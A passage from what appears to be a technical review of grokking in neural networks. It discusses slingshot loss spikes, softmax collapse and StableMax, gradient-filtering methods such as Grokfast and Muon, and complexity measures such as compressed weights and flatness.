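Another researcher compared slingshots with artificial jumps on sparse parity. The network had one layer of 128 hidden neurons, and 3 of the 40 inputs determined the answer. In 100 training runs with AdamW and cross-entropy, the researcher compared the test loss before and after three kinds of interval:

| Interval | Median change in the logarithm of the test loss |
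|---|---|
| Containing a slingshot | −0.44 |
| Of the same length, without a slingshot | −0.04 |
| After a random jump as large as the slingshot | −0.37 |

Slingshots lowered the test loss significantly more than ordinary training over the same period, but their advantage over random jumps was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from moving the weights a long way in any direction. This comparison is better than changing ε because it starts from the same point in training and doesn't shorten every later step. But a random jump doesn't update Adam's running averages as a slingshot does, and the result depends on defining a slingshot as a rise in training loss from below 0.01 to above 0.1.

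In one run, the researcher also reset AdamW's running averages shortly before each slingshot. The spikes became much smaller, and the final test loss was higher than in a run that started from the same weights and kept its slingshot.

The cause is clearest with the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once the network answers every training example correctly by a sufficient margin. The gradient then vanishes, and weight decay alone moves the weights. As they shrink, some example falls below the margin and its gradient returns. By then, v has decayed almost to zero. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the first step after the gradient returns is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 times the usual size. If the following gradients point the same way, the steps become even larger.

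This mechanism requires weight decay that acts separately from the gradient, as in AdamW. The researcher found no slingshots with ordinary Adam and could not reproduce those that Thilak and colleagues had reported without weight decay. In sparse parity, the weight norm jumped during the spike, whereas in the Apple experiments it grew beforehand and then levelled off. The two groups of experiments may therefore involve different instabilities that look alike in the training loss.

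### Grokking without slingshots

Several results rule out slingshots as a general cause of grokking. Gromov's networks grokked modular addition under plain gradient descent, and so did the polynomial networks of Kumar and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues suppressed the spikes by calculating the loss with higher precision, and their transformers still grokked with weight decay.

The narrower claim that slingshots set the time of generalization in the famous division run is harder to dismiss, and may well be true. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, point out that the earlier evidence for grokking without regularization came mainly from shallow networks trained with squared error. The division run used a transformer, cross-entropy, Adam and no weight decay. The logit growth that precedes a slingshot is strongest under these conditions, because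 larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy loss and nothing shrinks the weights. Testing the claim would require removing the spikes from the same network without making its late steps smaller.

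## Rounding errors in the softmax

Calculating the loss with more digits removes slingshots without shortening the optimizer's steps. This helps because the softmax adds numbers of very different sizes, and a computer may round away the small ones. Prieto and colleagues argued in January 2025 that this rounding error, which they named softmax collapse, can also stop a network from generalizing. Nanda and colleagues had already linked rounding to the loss spikes, but had not used it to explain anything else about grokking.

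### Small numbers that vanish in a sum

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. When a computer adds a very small number to a large one, the small number may be lost because the result has no digits left for it. This is called an absorption error. In Python, for example, 10¹⁰ + 10⁻¹⁰ is exactly equal to 10¹⁰ (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026, *A Survey on Grokking*).

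Standard software subtracts the largest logit from every logit before it calculates the softmax, because the exponentials could otherwise become too large to store. If the network is right, the correct answer then contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum of exponentials, and each wrong answer contributes less. If there are two possible answers and the correct one's logit is larger by m, the sum is 1 + exp(−m). The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the answer's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one.

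| Lead m | exp(−m) | Sum in 32-bit arithmetic | Gradient, correct answer | Gradient, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000045 | 1.000045 | −0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 17 | 0.000000041 | 1 | 0 | 0.000000041 |

When the correct logit leads the wrong one by 10, training raises it and lowers the other by the same amount. At a lead of 17, rounding removes the smaller term from the softmax sum, so the correct answer gets a probability of exactly 1 and a loss and gradient of exactly 0. The wrong answer's gradient is still nonzero, because the computer doesn't have to add 1 to get it.

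Barron and colleagues put the threshold at a lead of 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic and 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format.

### Larger logits, same answers

Leads of this size arise because a network that has fitted its training data can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by multiplying all its logits by the same factor. This usually happens through larger weights, and it doesn't change the network's answers. Prieto and colleagues call it naive loss minimization. In their networks, the updates soon pointed largely in the same direction as the weights. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between updates and weights rose to 0.9, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

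The effects appeared in a fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When it trained on 40% of the addition table, the softmax collapsed on the training examples before test accuracy improved. With more data, test accuracy rose until the collapse, then stopped improving. Calculating the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic delayed the collapse and let accuracy rise further. The same pattern appeared under gradient descent with rescaled steps, so it doesn't depend on Adam.

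This may explain why small training sets often seem to need weight decay. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), for example, networks that learned modular addition and multiplication together generalized at every weight decay from 0.1 to 1, but never at zero. According to Prieto and colleagues, a smaller training set is easier to memorize, so logits grow sooner and collapse comes earlier.

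They tested the role of memorization by changing the inputs. A network normally receives each number modulo 113 as a list of 113 digits, one of them 1 and the rest 0. When they instead gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits, training and test accuracy rose together without weight decay. Xu and colleagues had found a similar benefit from ordinary binary digits, which carry information about the numbers. Since random codes carry no such information, making the training data harder to memorize was apparently enough to make the two accuracies rise together.

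Prieto and colleagues tested whether losing the correct answer's gradient is enough to stop learning. They took a network that was about to generalize and multiplied its correct logits by zero from epoch 6,000 onwards, and learning stopped. But this intervention is cruder than real collapse because it also changes all the probabilities, and therefore the gradients of the wrong answers.

### StableMax

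If collapse prevents grokking, avoiding it should allow a network to grok without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

The result is called StableMax. It turns logits of 17 and 0 into 18 and 1, so the correct answer has a probability of 18/19, or about 95%, and still receives a substantial gradient.

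The fully connected network had stayed at chance with the ordinary softmax, but with StableMax it generalized late on three tasks, including sparse parity and modular addition with 40% of the table. Its weight norm grew substantially as it generalized, another case that theories based on shrinking weights can't explain. In modular addition, the output weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, as in the networks of Nanda and colleagues. Prieto and colleagues describe this evidence as superficial, but it suggests that the periodic structure can form without a cleanup by weight decay.

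StableMax changes more than the rounding. At a lead of 17, the exact softmax loss would be 0.00000004, while the StableMax loss is 0.054. StableMax would therefore give the network a much stronger training signal even on a computer with unlimited precision. Increasing the precision is a cleaner test, but it gave a weaker result. In 64-bit arithmetic the network still failed with 40% of the table, which Prieto and colleagues attribute to collapse at the higher threshold.

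Removing rounding errors may also help little if the gradients are too small to move the weights. According to Liu, Cao and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues estimated that gradient descent under cross-entropy without weight decay would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok. Adam largely avoids this problem because it divides its updates by the size of recent gradients. Barron and colleagues' corrected loss, which changes only the rounding, raised test accuracy in a network without weight decay, but this doesn't show that rounding is the only obstacle on smaller training sets.

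Label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct answer slightly below 1, also prevented collapse, but the network generalized only partly. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to a side effect of label smoothing, but it still means avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee full generalization.

### A gradient that only turns the weights

The second remedy acts earlier, on the growth of the logits. At each step, Prieto and colleagues remove the part of the gradient g that points along the weights θ:

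g⊥ = g − (θ · g / θ · θ) θ.

Suppose a network has two weights, θ = (3, 4), and the gradient g is (−2, −1). Ordinary gradient descent would move the weights in the direction (2, 1), which increases their norm and turns the weight vector slightly. Here θ · g is −10 and θ · θ is 25, so g⊥, the part of g perpendicular to θ, is (−0.8, 0.6). Using g⊥ instead moves the weights in the direction (0.8, −0.6). A small step in this direction turns the weight vector but hardly changes its norm.

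With this change, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps under gradient descent without weight decay, with no initial phase of memorization. On modular addition, the fully connected network reached high test accuracy sooner with the projected gradient than with the best weight decay the team tried. These methods are mainly diagnostic, and neither is a general improvement. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, StableMax lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 65.9%, and the projected gradient made little difference.

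The result is good evidence that growth in the direction of the weights causes much of the delay in these networks, but it doesn't show whether the larger weights or the larger logits cause the harm. With gradient descent, the projection keeps the weight norm almost constant, much as Liu, Michaud and Tegmark did when they removed the delay in *Omnigrok*.

Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the effect of the weight norm from that of logit size. Truong trained fully connected networks on modular addition, held the weight norm fixed, and divided the logits by a constant temperature before calculating the loss. The temperature changes the size of the logits used in the loss without changing the norm.

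| | Addition modulo 59 | Addition modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to generalize at the baseline norm | 3,675 | 1,775 |
| Steps with a norm 15% higher | 12,600 | 6,050 |
| Share of the extra time removed by restoring the logit size | 83% | 89% |

The time to memorize hardly changed with the temperature, so the effect was specific to the delay. In these networks, the weight norm therefore acted mostly through the logits, which supports Prieto and colleagues' emphasis on logit growth.

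But Truong chose norms at which softmax collapse did not occur. Large logits can therefore more than triple the time to generalize even when rounding has no effect, presumably because they shrink the gradients. Collapse is the extreme case, in which the correct answer's gradient is exactly zero.

### Weight decay as a guard

Weight decay shrinks the weights along the direction in which naive loss minimization enlarges them. Prieto and colleagues conclude that its main roles in grokking are to stop this growth and to prevent rounding errors. Grokking is delayed because weight decay is at first too weak to stop the growth. Early in training, enlarging the weights lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the weight penalty. Later the two effects balance, and only changes that improve the answers in some other way still lower the total loss.

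The same reasoning may explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok when trained with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Naive loss minimization enlarges each weight in proportion to its size. The penalty shrinks large and small weights by the same amount, so it can be too weak to stop the large ones from growing. Prieto and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it separately.

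The role of weight decay is clearest in a cross-entropy version of the *Omnigrok* experiment on handwritten digits. With 200 training images and starting weights 100 times the usual size, nearly every example collapsed early in training. The network then stopped improving without weight decay, but with it the weights shrank, fewer examples collapsed, and test accuracy jumped. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* also reports that generalization in this setting came entirely from the falling weight norm, and that different optimizers performed alike. One would expect this if the training examples supply almost no gradient.

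Weight decay doesn't always keep a network out of collapse. Barron and colleagues calculated where the lead stops growing under AdamW. A weight stops changing when Adam's step and the weight decay cancel:

g / (|g| + ε) = −λθ,

where g is the gradient, λ is the weight decay, θ is the weight and ε is Adam's small constant. The gradient shrinks roughly as exp(−m) as the lead m grows. Once it is smaller than ε, the step shrinks with it, and the balance comes at a lead of about ln(1/ε). For the usual ε of 0.00000001 this is 18.4, just above the 32-bit threshold. For an ε ten times larger it is 16.1, just below.

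In the experiments on addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the standard loss reached an average test accuracy of 93% in bfloat16, the format with the lowest threshold. This was hardly lower than in 32-bit arithmetic, although the lead stalled at about 5. The corrected loss again reached 100%. Collapse made these networks less accurate, but they still generalized to most of the test data, so the claim that collapse prevents grokking holds only for training without weight decay.

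### How collapse leads to a slingshot

Prieto and colleagues thought that slingshots might help a network escape from collapse, but left open whether collapse also causes slingshots. In *Grokking or Glitching?* (May 2026), Liu, Cao and colleagues proposed a mechanism by which it could, starting from the gradients that remain for the wrong answers.

The last layer, or classifier, has one list of weights for each of the K possible answers, and its inputs are the features. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for the K logits add up to zero. Whatever training adds to one list it takes from the others, so the average of the lists never moves. After collapse, the correct answer's share is missing, and the sum is positive. Let w̄ be the average list, h̄ the average feature vector, and δ the total probability of the wrong answers. In each step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the surviving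 gradients change the two averages by

w̄ ← w̄ − (ηδ/K) h̄

h̄ ← h̄ − ηδ w̄.

The averages push each other in opposite directions, and both grow exponentially, by a factor of 1 + ηδ/√K per step. Liu, Cao and colleagues call this numerical feature inflation. In their experiments, the two averages became almost exactly opposite, as predicted. The proof assumes that the features of all examples with the same answer are nearly identical, and that training can change the features freely.

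A rough calculation indicates why the effect needs very large steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, 97 answers and a δ of 0.0000001, the averages would take about 10¹¹ steps to grow by a factor of 2.7. When gradients are tiny, Adam can multiply them by as much as 100,000, which reduces the number of steps to about 1,000.

During inflation, the examples closest to the decision boundary have the largest δ and move fastest, and the lead of some eventually falls below the threshold. The correct-answer gradient for those examples then returns at about 0.00000012, after a period in which the average gradient was 0.000000003. Adam has adjusted its denominator to the smaller value, so the team calculates that the step should be about 0.0004, compared with typical steps of 0.00001 before the spike. The measured steps in the classifier clustered at plus and minus 0.0004.

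Two interventions support this explanation. The spikes disappeared when Liu, Cao and colleagues calculated only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic and kept the weights in 32-bit. They also disappeared when the team subtracted the average gradient from every logit's gradient, which makes the gradients sum to zero again. The image network ResNet18 never had spikes, which also fits the theory, because its δ fell too quickly for exponential growth to develop.

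### Generalization without the spikes

Each spike came with a step up in test accuracy on modular division. Liu, Cao and colleagues suggest that the spikes act as perturbations that may help the network find flatter solutions. For the runs without spikes, they discuss the loss and the growth of the weights and features, but not test accuracy. They therefore explain the spikes but do not show that the network needed them to generalize. The missing comparison is test accuracy on division without weight decay and with the loss in 64-bit arithmetic.

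With weight decay and the corrected loss, Barron and colleagues' networks also reached 100% test accuracy without spikes on addition modulo 113, and on a² + b² and a³ + b modulo 97. Subtracting the average gradient also removes the spikes by restoring the zero sum, but it gives the correct answer only 1/K of the gradient it should have. On addition modulo 31, this method reached 98% test accuracy with the usual ε but less than 50% with an ε of 10⁻¹² or below. Collapse thus causes spikes by unbalancing the sum and separately slows learning by removing gradient from the correct answer, so a network can lose the spikes and still fail to generalize.

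### Networks trained with squared error

Squared error uses no softmax, so it can't cause softmax collapse, and minimizing it doesn't make a network's outputs grow indefinitely. Yet Gromov's networks and those of Kumar and colleagues grokked with squared error and no weight decay. Softmax collapse therefore can't be a general cause of grokking.

In Truong's experiments, holding the norm 15% higher also delayed generalization under squared error, by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. With that loss, the targets fix the size of the logits, so the temperature could barely change it. The norm must have acted in some other way, which Truong doesn't identify.

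Prieto and colleagues hold that squared error naturally protects against naive loss minimization, and they use this to explain why shallow networks can grok without weight decay. But networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize under the same conditions at any output scale the team tried. Neither rounding in the softmax nor unlimited logit growth can explain that failure.

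## Amplifying slow gradients

Before Prieto and colleagues shortened the delay by removing one part of the gradient, Lee, Kang and colleagues at Seoul National University had shortened it by amplifying another part. In *Grokfast* (2024), they treat each weight's gradient over training as a signal with fast and slow variations. Training loss falls quickly in a grokking run and test loss falls late, so they supposed that the fast part of the signal drives memorization and the slow part drives generalization. Amplifying the slow part should then make the network generalize sooner.

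### The filter

The method adds a few lines of code to ordinary training. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It computes the gradient g on the current minibatch.
2. It updates a running average of past gradients: μ ← αμ + (1 − α)g.
3. It multiplies the average by a factor λ and adds it to the gradient: ĝ = g + λμ.
4. It passes ĝ to the optimizer, which changes the weights in the usual way.

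The constant α sets how far back the average reaches, roughly 1/(1 − α) steps. In an invented example, the filter is applied to the gradients of two weights, with α = 0.8 and λ = 2. One weight has a gradient of 1 at every step, and the other's gradient alternates between 1 and −1. For simplicity, both averages start at zero.

| Step | Steady gradient | Average | Passed on | Alternating gradient | Average | Passed on |
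|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.72 | −1 | −0.04 | −1.08 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.49 | 1.98 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.34 |

If this continues, the steady gradient grows to 3, triple its original size, while the alternating one settles at about ±1.2. With α = 0.98, the value in Lee and colleagues' main experiment with this version, the steady gradient would still triple, but the alternating one would settle at ±1.02, almost unchanged.

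Lee and colleagues first tried a version that averages the last 100 gradients with equal weight. It has to store all of them, and each step took 2.4 times as long. The running average needs only one extra number per weight and hardly slows training.

### The fiftyfold speed-up

The main test was multiplication modulo 97, with a two-layer transformer and the Adam optimizer. Without the filter, the network took about 97 times as many steps to reach 95% test accuracy as to reach 95% training accuracy.

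| Filter | Weight decay | Steps to 95% test accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39,890 | – |
| Last 100 gradients | 0 | 2,940 | 13.6 |
| Last 100 gradients, from step 500 | 0 | 1,920 | 20.8 |
| Last 100 gradients | 0.01 | 790 | 50.5 |
| Running average | 0.005 | 910 | 43.8 |

The claimed fiftyfold speed-up is for a network with both the filter and weight decay, relative to a network with neither. The filter alone accounts for a factor of 13.6, and adding weight decay accounts for a further 3.7. Lee and colleagues report that the same weight decay without the filter made training unstable, so the two seem to work better together.

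Starting the filter at step 500, after the network had memorized its training data, worked better than using it throughout. This fits the idea that slow gradients matter mainly for generalization. Another ablation fits it less well, because the network did not converge when the researchers used only the average gradient after step 500 and dropped the current one. If the fast part of the gradient served only memorization, a network that had already memorized should not have needed it. But the gradients in a 100-step average are about 50 steps old on average, and the failure could also have come from this delay, since stale gradients can destabilize training by themselves.

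The original idea also fits full-batch training poorly. Random sampling does not make the gradient fluctuate in such training, yet the transformers of Nanda and colleagues still memorized long before they generalized. "Fast" would have to mean short-lived in these runs, rather than rapidly fluctuating like the components that the filter does not amplify.

### Digits, molecules and film reviews

Lee and colleagues also tested the filter on the three tasks from *Omnigrok*, in which enlarged starting weights produce a delay. On MNIST, it reduced the number of steps from 44,022 to 2,001, a factor of 22. (The paper gives the threshold as 95% test accuracy, but the final accuracies were 89.8% without the filter and 91.2% with it, so the real threshold must have been lower.)

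The settings make it doubtful that the filter produced this gain. With λ at only 0.1, the filter could enlarge a steady gradient by at most 10%. The filtered run used a weight decay of 2, while the paper describes the baseline's remaining settings only as defaults. *Omnigrok* had found that stronger weight decay shortens this delay, so much of the speed-up may come from the weight decay.

In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) repeated the MNIST comparison from ten random starts without changing the weight decay. With squared error, the loss Lee and colleagues used, the filter reduced the number of steps needed to reach 85% test accuracy by a factor of only 1.08, well within the variation between runs. The filter was ineffective with cross-entropy.

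The results on the other two tasks concern final performance more than delay. On the QM9 molecules, the lowest test loss fell from 0.0066 to 0.0035. On IMDb film reviews, the best test accuracy rose from 84% to 90%, with a weight decay of 10 in the filtered run.

### Momentum and a larger learning rate

At the usual setting of β₁ = 0.9, Adam's running average passes on a steady gradient in full and reduces an alternating one to about 5%, so ordinary momentum already strongly favours slow gradients. The filter averages over about 50 steps instead of 10, and it adds this average to the current gradient before passing the sum to the optimizer. Lee and colleagues compare this to Nesterov's momentum, a variant that also combines the average with the current gradient.

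Under plain gradient descent, the filter can have almost the same effect as a larger learning rate. If the gradient hardly changes over 50 steps, adding twice its average triples every update. Under Adam the effect is more selective, because Adam divides by the gradient's recent size. A weight with a perfectly steady gradient moves at the same speed with or without the filter. If the gradient instead consists of a steady 0.1 and an alternating ±1, Adam moves the weight in the steady direction at about a tenth of the learning rate per step, and the filter raises this to about 0.28 of the learning rate. Tripling the learning rate would speed up the drift by a similar amount but also triple the back-and-forth movement. Lee and colleagues prove that filtering the gradients is equivalent to filtering the updates, but only for optimizers that don't divide by the gradient's recent size, and their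 experiments used Adam and AdamW.

This calculation also limits what amplification can explain. With λ = 5, the value in the 13.6-fold result, the filter makes a slow gradient at most six times as large. Following its usual path six times as fast, the network would have generalized about six times sooner, so it must have taken a different path. Lee and colleagues found that accelerated networks ended about 16 times closer to their starting weights than ordinary ones, but the accelerated runs also used weight decay, and the ordinary ones trained for 300,000 steps without it.

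A learning-rate control would have been useful, since changing the rate alone can also have a large effect. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97. Raising AdamW's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.003 cut the mean time to 95% test accuracy from 6,750 steps to 838, an eightfold speed-up without any filter. But the faster networks kept falling back below the threshold, so the time after which accuracy stayed above 95% hardly changed, from 7,633 steps to 7,769.

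### A learned gradient transformation

*NeuralGrok* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a second, very small network to determine which parts of the gradient to amplify. The small network takes the main network's gradient and assigns each entry a share of the total. The method then multiplies each entry by its share and rescales the result to a fixed length. It also sets aside 2% of the training data and, every few steps, adjusts the small network so that the resulting updates to the main network lower the loss on that data.

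They compared this method with both versions of Grokfast, using a weight decay of 0.001 throughout. The table gives the number of steps needed to reach 95% test accuracy. A dash means that the network did not reach it within a million steps.

| Task | Ordinary training | Grokfast, window | Grokfast, running average | NeuralGrok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b mod 97 | 1,650 | 1,780 | 1,820 | 900 |
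| a − b mod 97 | 4,330 | 2,990 | 1,340 | 1,467 |
| a × b mod 97 | 1,280 | 1,150 | 1,400 | 918 |
| a² − b mod 97 | 4,820 | 3,830 | 2,730 | 1,845 |
| ac + bd − e mod 7 | – | 8,853 | – | 1,896 |

Grokfast helped on subtraction and on a² − b, slowed addition slightly, and made little difference to multiplication, the task on which Lee and colleagues had reported the fiftyfold speed-up. The difference in baselines explains much of the contrast. Ordinary training took 39,890 steps in Lee and colleagues' experiment but only 1,280 here, with a little weight decay. Other settings may also have differed, but when a network generalizes this early, Grokfast has little delay to remove. The window version made the hardest task learnable, which is better evidence for it than the small gains elsewhere. Like ordinary training, the running-average version was unstable, and its accuracy repeatedly collapsed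 after peaking.

NeuralGrok was up to three times as fast as ordinary training, but part of the benefit comes from rescaling the gradient to a fixed length. When Zhou and colleagues did only this, without a second network, the main network still learned the hardest task.

The method's design is better evidence about Lee and colleagues' theory than its speed is. The second network receives only the current gradient, one entry at a time, so it can't distinguish slow variations from fast ones, yet it still shortens the delay. The transformation it learns is also specific to the task. One learned on other operations did not remove the delay on subtraction, though a general rule such as "amplify whatever changes slowly" should have transferred.

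### The Muon optimizer

The gradient of a weight matrix is also a matrix, which one can split into independent directions with different strengths, called singular values. Gradient descent changes the weights a hundred times as fast along a direction with a strength of 10 as along one with a strength of 0.1. Muon, an optimizer from 2024, takes a running average of the gradients and makes all the strengths approximately equal, a step called orthogonalization, so the weights change at about the same speed along both directions.

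*Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) compared Muon with AdamW on modular arithmetic, greatest common divisors and parity, using three versions of the softmax. Averaged across all tasks and softmax versions, networks first reached 95% test accuracy after 153.09 passes through the data with AdamW and 102.89 with Muon, about a third fewer. The comparison is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the learning rates, and how long AdamW takes depends strongly on its learning rate.

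Tveit and colleagues offer five reasons for the effect, among them wider exploration and protection against softmax collapse, but did not test them separately. Wang separated two components of Muon on addition modulo 97, at a learning rate of 0.001 and with five random starts:

| Optimizer | First reaches 95% | Stays above 95% from |
|---|---|---|
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Orthogonalization only | 1,744 | 1,744 |
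| Muon's scaling factor only | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |

The gain came from orthogonalization and is larger when measured by lasting generalization. But the advantage depends on the task. On subtraction, full Muon took 8,925 steps to first reach 95% and failed in one of five runs, while AdamW took 5,850 steps. Wang attributes the slowdown to the scaling factor, but standard orthogonalization without it still took 6,230 steps, more than AdamW.

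Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, apply the same operation to the current gradient, without averaging over time. In their experiments on modular addition and multiplication, two-layer networks generalized after a few passes through the data. Like Levi and colleagues in their linear models, they attribute the delay to directions in which training is slow. They describe the method as a simplified relative of Grokfast because it reduces "high-frequency" directions. But in their formula these are the directions in which the current gradient is strong, and a strong gradient can be steady over time.

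### What a successful accelerator shows

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* infers from Lee and colleagues' speed-up that slow gradients drive generalization. The same reasoning would prove several other theories, because other interventions also shorten the delay. These include removing the part of the gradient along the weights and transferring embeddings from a smaller network. Walker and colleagues penalized the network for responding strongly to small changes in its inputs, which cut the steps on MNIST by a factor of 7.6 with cross-entropy. The penalty did not help a transformer learning modular addition until they fixed the embeddings. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that moving every weight by the same amount, in a direction set only by the sign of its current gradient, almost eliminated the delay on addition modulo 59.

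Several of these methods increase the effect of weak gradients on training. Grokfast enlarges gradients that are weak but persistent. Muon and egalitarian gradient descent enlarge weak directions within a matrix, and the sign method enlarges the steps of individual weights with weak gradients. All of them should help whenever the gradient towards the generalizing solution is weak after memorization. Lazy training, large logits and noisy directions in a linear model can each weaken this gradient, so success with such a method can't show which of these is the cause.

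Accelerating grokking may also change what a network learns. In Wang's experiments, AdamW concentrated the embeddings on a few frequencies, as in the networks of Nanda and colleagues, while Muon left them spread almost evenly over all frequencies. By this coarse measure, Muon did not simply speed up the formation of the usual circuit. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) also warns that an accelerated model can differ from its baseline in several properties at once.

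Another problem is that the delay before generalization varies by chance. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, five runs of the same two-layer network differed only in their random initialization. Four had delays between 20,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth did not generalize within 400,000. The delay can therefore differ tenfold between two single runs without any intervention.

Combining two methods that accelerate grokking could in principle show whether they act on the same cause, since independent effects should multiply. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) added Grokfast to a method that shapes the network's representations. None of ten runs generalized at Grokfast's standard strength, and five did at a tenth of that strength, with no gain over the other method alone. The paper attributes the failure to poor tuning, so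 the experiment does not settle whether the two methods act on the same cause.

Suppressing a supposed cause is often more informative than boosting it. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tested both on three kinds of task. Suppression delayed or prevented generalization on all three. Boosting had no effect on modular arithmetic, sped up generalization on one language task, and helped on the other only when it was mild. Truong's experiment with logit size went further by reversing most of the delay it added.

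Lee and colleagues did not try removing the slow part of the gradient while keeping the fast part. If their theory is right, a network trained this way should memorize its training data about as quickly as before and then fail to generalize.

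## Complexity and flatness as common measures

Small weights, a Fourier circuit and a few sparse-parity neurons all look simpler than the memorizing solutions they replace. Some researchers therefore propose that the rival accounts describe the same event, a fall in the complexity of what the network has learned. Bertolotti and Cazzola state this as the condition that there is a measure of complexity by which, of any two sets of weights that fit the training data, the more complex one has the higher test loss.

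Explaining grokking this way depends on which measure is used. The weight norm is the best-known candidate, but some networks generalize while their norm grows. Researchers have also tried the compressed size of the weights, the density of linear regions near the data, the flatness of the loss, and a quantity from statistics called the local learning coefficient.

### Compressed weights

DeMoss and colleagues measure a network's complexity by the size of the smallest file that can hold it. The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A very short program can print a million ones, but printing a million random coin tosses takes a program about as long as the list. No method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, but a compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that produces the original data, so their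 combined size gives an upper limit.

Compressing the weights directly reveals almost nothing, because noise from the random start and from training fills most of the file. DeMoss and colleagues remove this noise first:

1. They split each weight matrix into independent directions and keep only the strongest ones.
2. They round the remaining numbers to multiples of a fixed step.
3. They compress the result with bzip2, a standard program.
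4. They accept the file only if the training loss has changed by less than a limit ε, and search for the settings of the first two steps that give the smallest file.

The resulting files are 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods. Most of the results use a generous limit, an ε of 1. A change of that size could lower the probability of a correct answer from nearly 100% to 37%, but stricter and looser limits gave the same pattern.

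The networks were small transformers trained on the four arithmetic operations modulo 113. In regularized networks, complexity rose during memorization and fell as the network generalized. Without regularization, it stayed high and the networks never generalized. The pattern depends on a good compression method, since with rounding alone it did not appear in the addition and subtraction networks trained with weight decay.

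File size has an advantage over the weight norm as a measure of complexity. The information a weight can store depends on its range divided by its precision, and weight decay limits only the range. A small weight can hold many digits of detail, and a network of large weights can be simple. Complexity could therefore fall in runs where the norm grows. DeMoss and colleagues could not test this because none of their networks generalized without regularization.

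They also connect compression to a theorem that limits test error. Leaving out small terms, it reads

test error ≤ training error + √(K / 2n),

where K is the network's Kolmogorov complexity and n is the number of training examples. With about 2,550 training sums, the limit drops below 100% only if the network fits into less than a kilobyte. None of the networks came close, so the theorem supports the general link between compression and generalization but guarantees nothing about these networks.

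### Linear regions near the data

Each neuron in a ReLU network is either on or off for a given input. The output is a linear function of the input as long as no neuron switches. The switching points divide the inputs into regions, and the function can bend more where there are more regions.

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, define local complexity as the number of neurons that change state near a data point. They step a short distance from the point in several random directions and check which neurons change state. For example, a neuron that computes 2x − 1 changes state at x = 0.5. With steps of length 0.05, it counts towards the local complexity at x = 0.48 but not at x = 0.6. The calculation doesn't require labels or a loss function.

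During training, local complexity typically fell, rose and fell again. In the last phase, the regions moved away from the training points and gathered around the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. The function became smoother near the data and less smooth near the boundary. Complexity moved from one place to another, so the compressed file need not have become smaller.

Humayun and colleagues also looked for delays in a different kind of accuracy. After each training step, they altered the test images slightly in ways designed to mislead the current network. Accuracy on these adversarial examples often rose long after ordinary test accuracy, an effect they call delayed robustness. They found it in:

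- fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits
- convolutional networks trained on the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100
- the image network ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet
- a 12-layer language model that predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works

None of these networks needed enlarged starting weights, and the effect appeared with and without weight decay. ResNet18's accuracy on the altered CIFAR-10 images began to rise after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 steps it was almost as high as on ordinary test images. The effect did not occur with batch normalization, which rescales a network's signals using averages over each minibatch.

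The word "always" in the title therefore fits robustness better than generalization. In the ResNet18 run, the regions started moving only after ordinary test accuracy had levelled off, so their movement can't have caused the network to generalize. In a transformer that learned modular addition, the regions moved during grokking.

### Flatness

Researchers often measure how flat the loss is around a solution by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. A known defect of the trace is that it depends on how a network stores a function as well as on the function itself. For the earlier model with two weights and the output uv, if the loss is ½(uv − 1)², the trace at any solution is u² + v². It equals 2 for u = v = 1 and about 16 for u = 4 and v = 0.25, although the output is the same.

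Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, avoid this with relative flatness, which multiplies the curvature by the size of the weights. For the last layer of a network trained with cross-entropy, they calculate it for each example as

κ = ‖W‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ_c p_c(1 − p_c),

where W contains the last layer's weights, φ is the list of features it receives, and p_c is the probability of answer c. A low κ means a flat solution.

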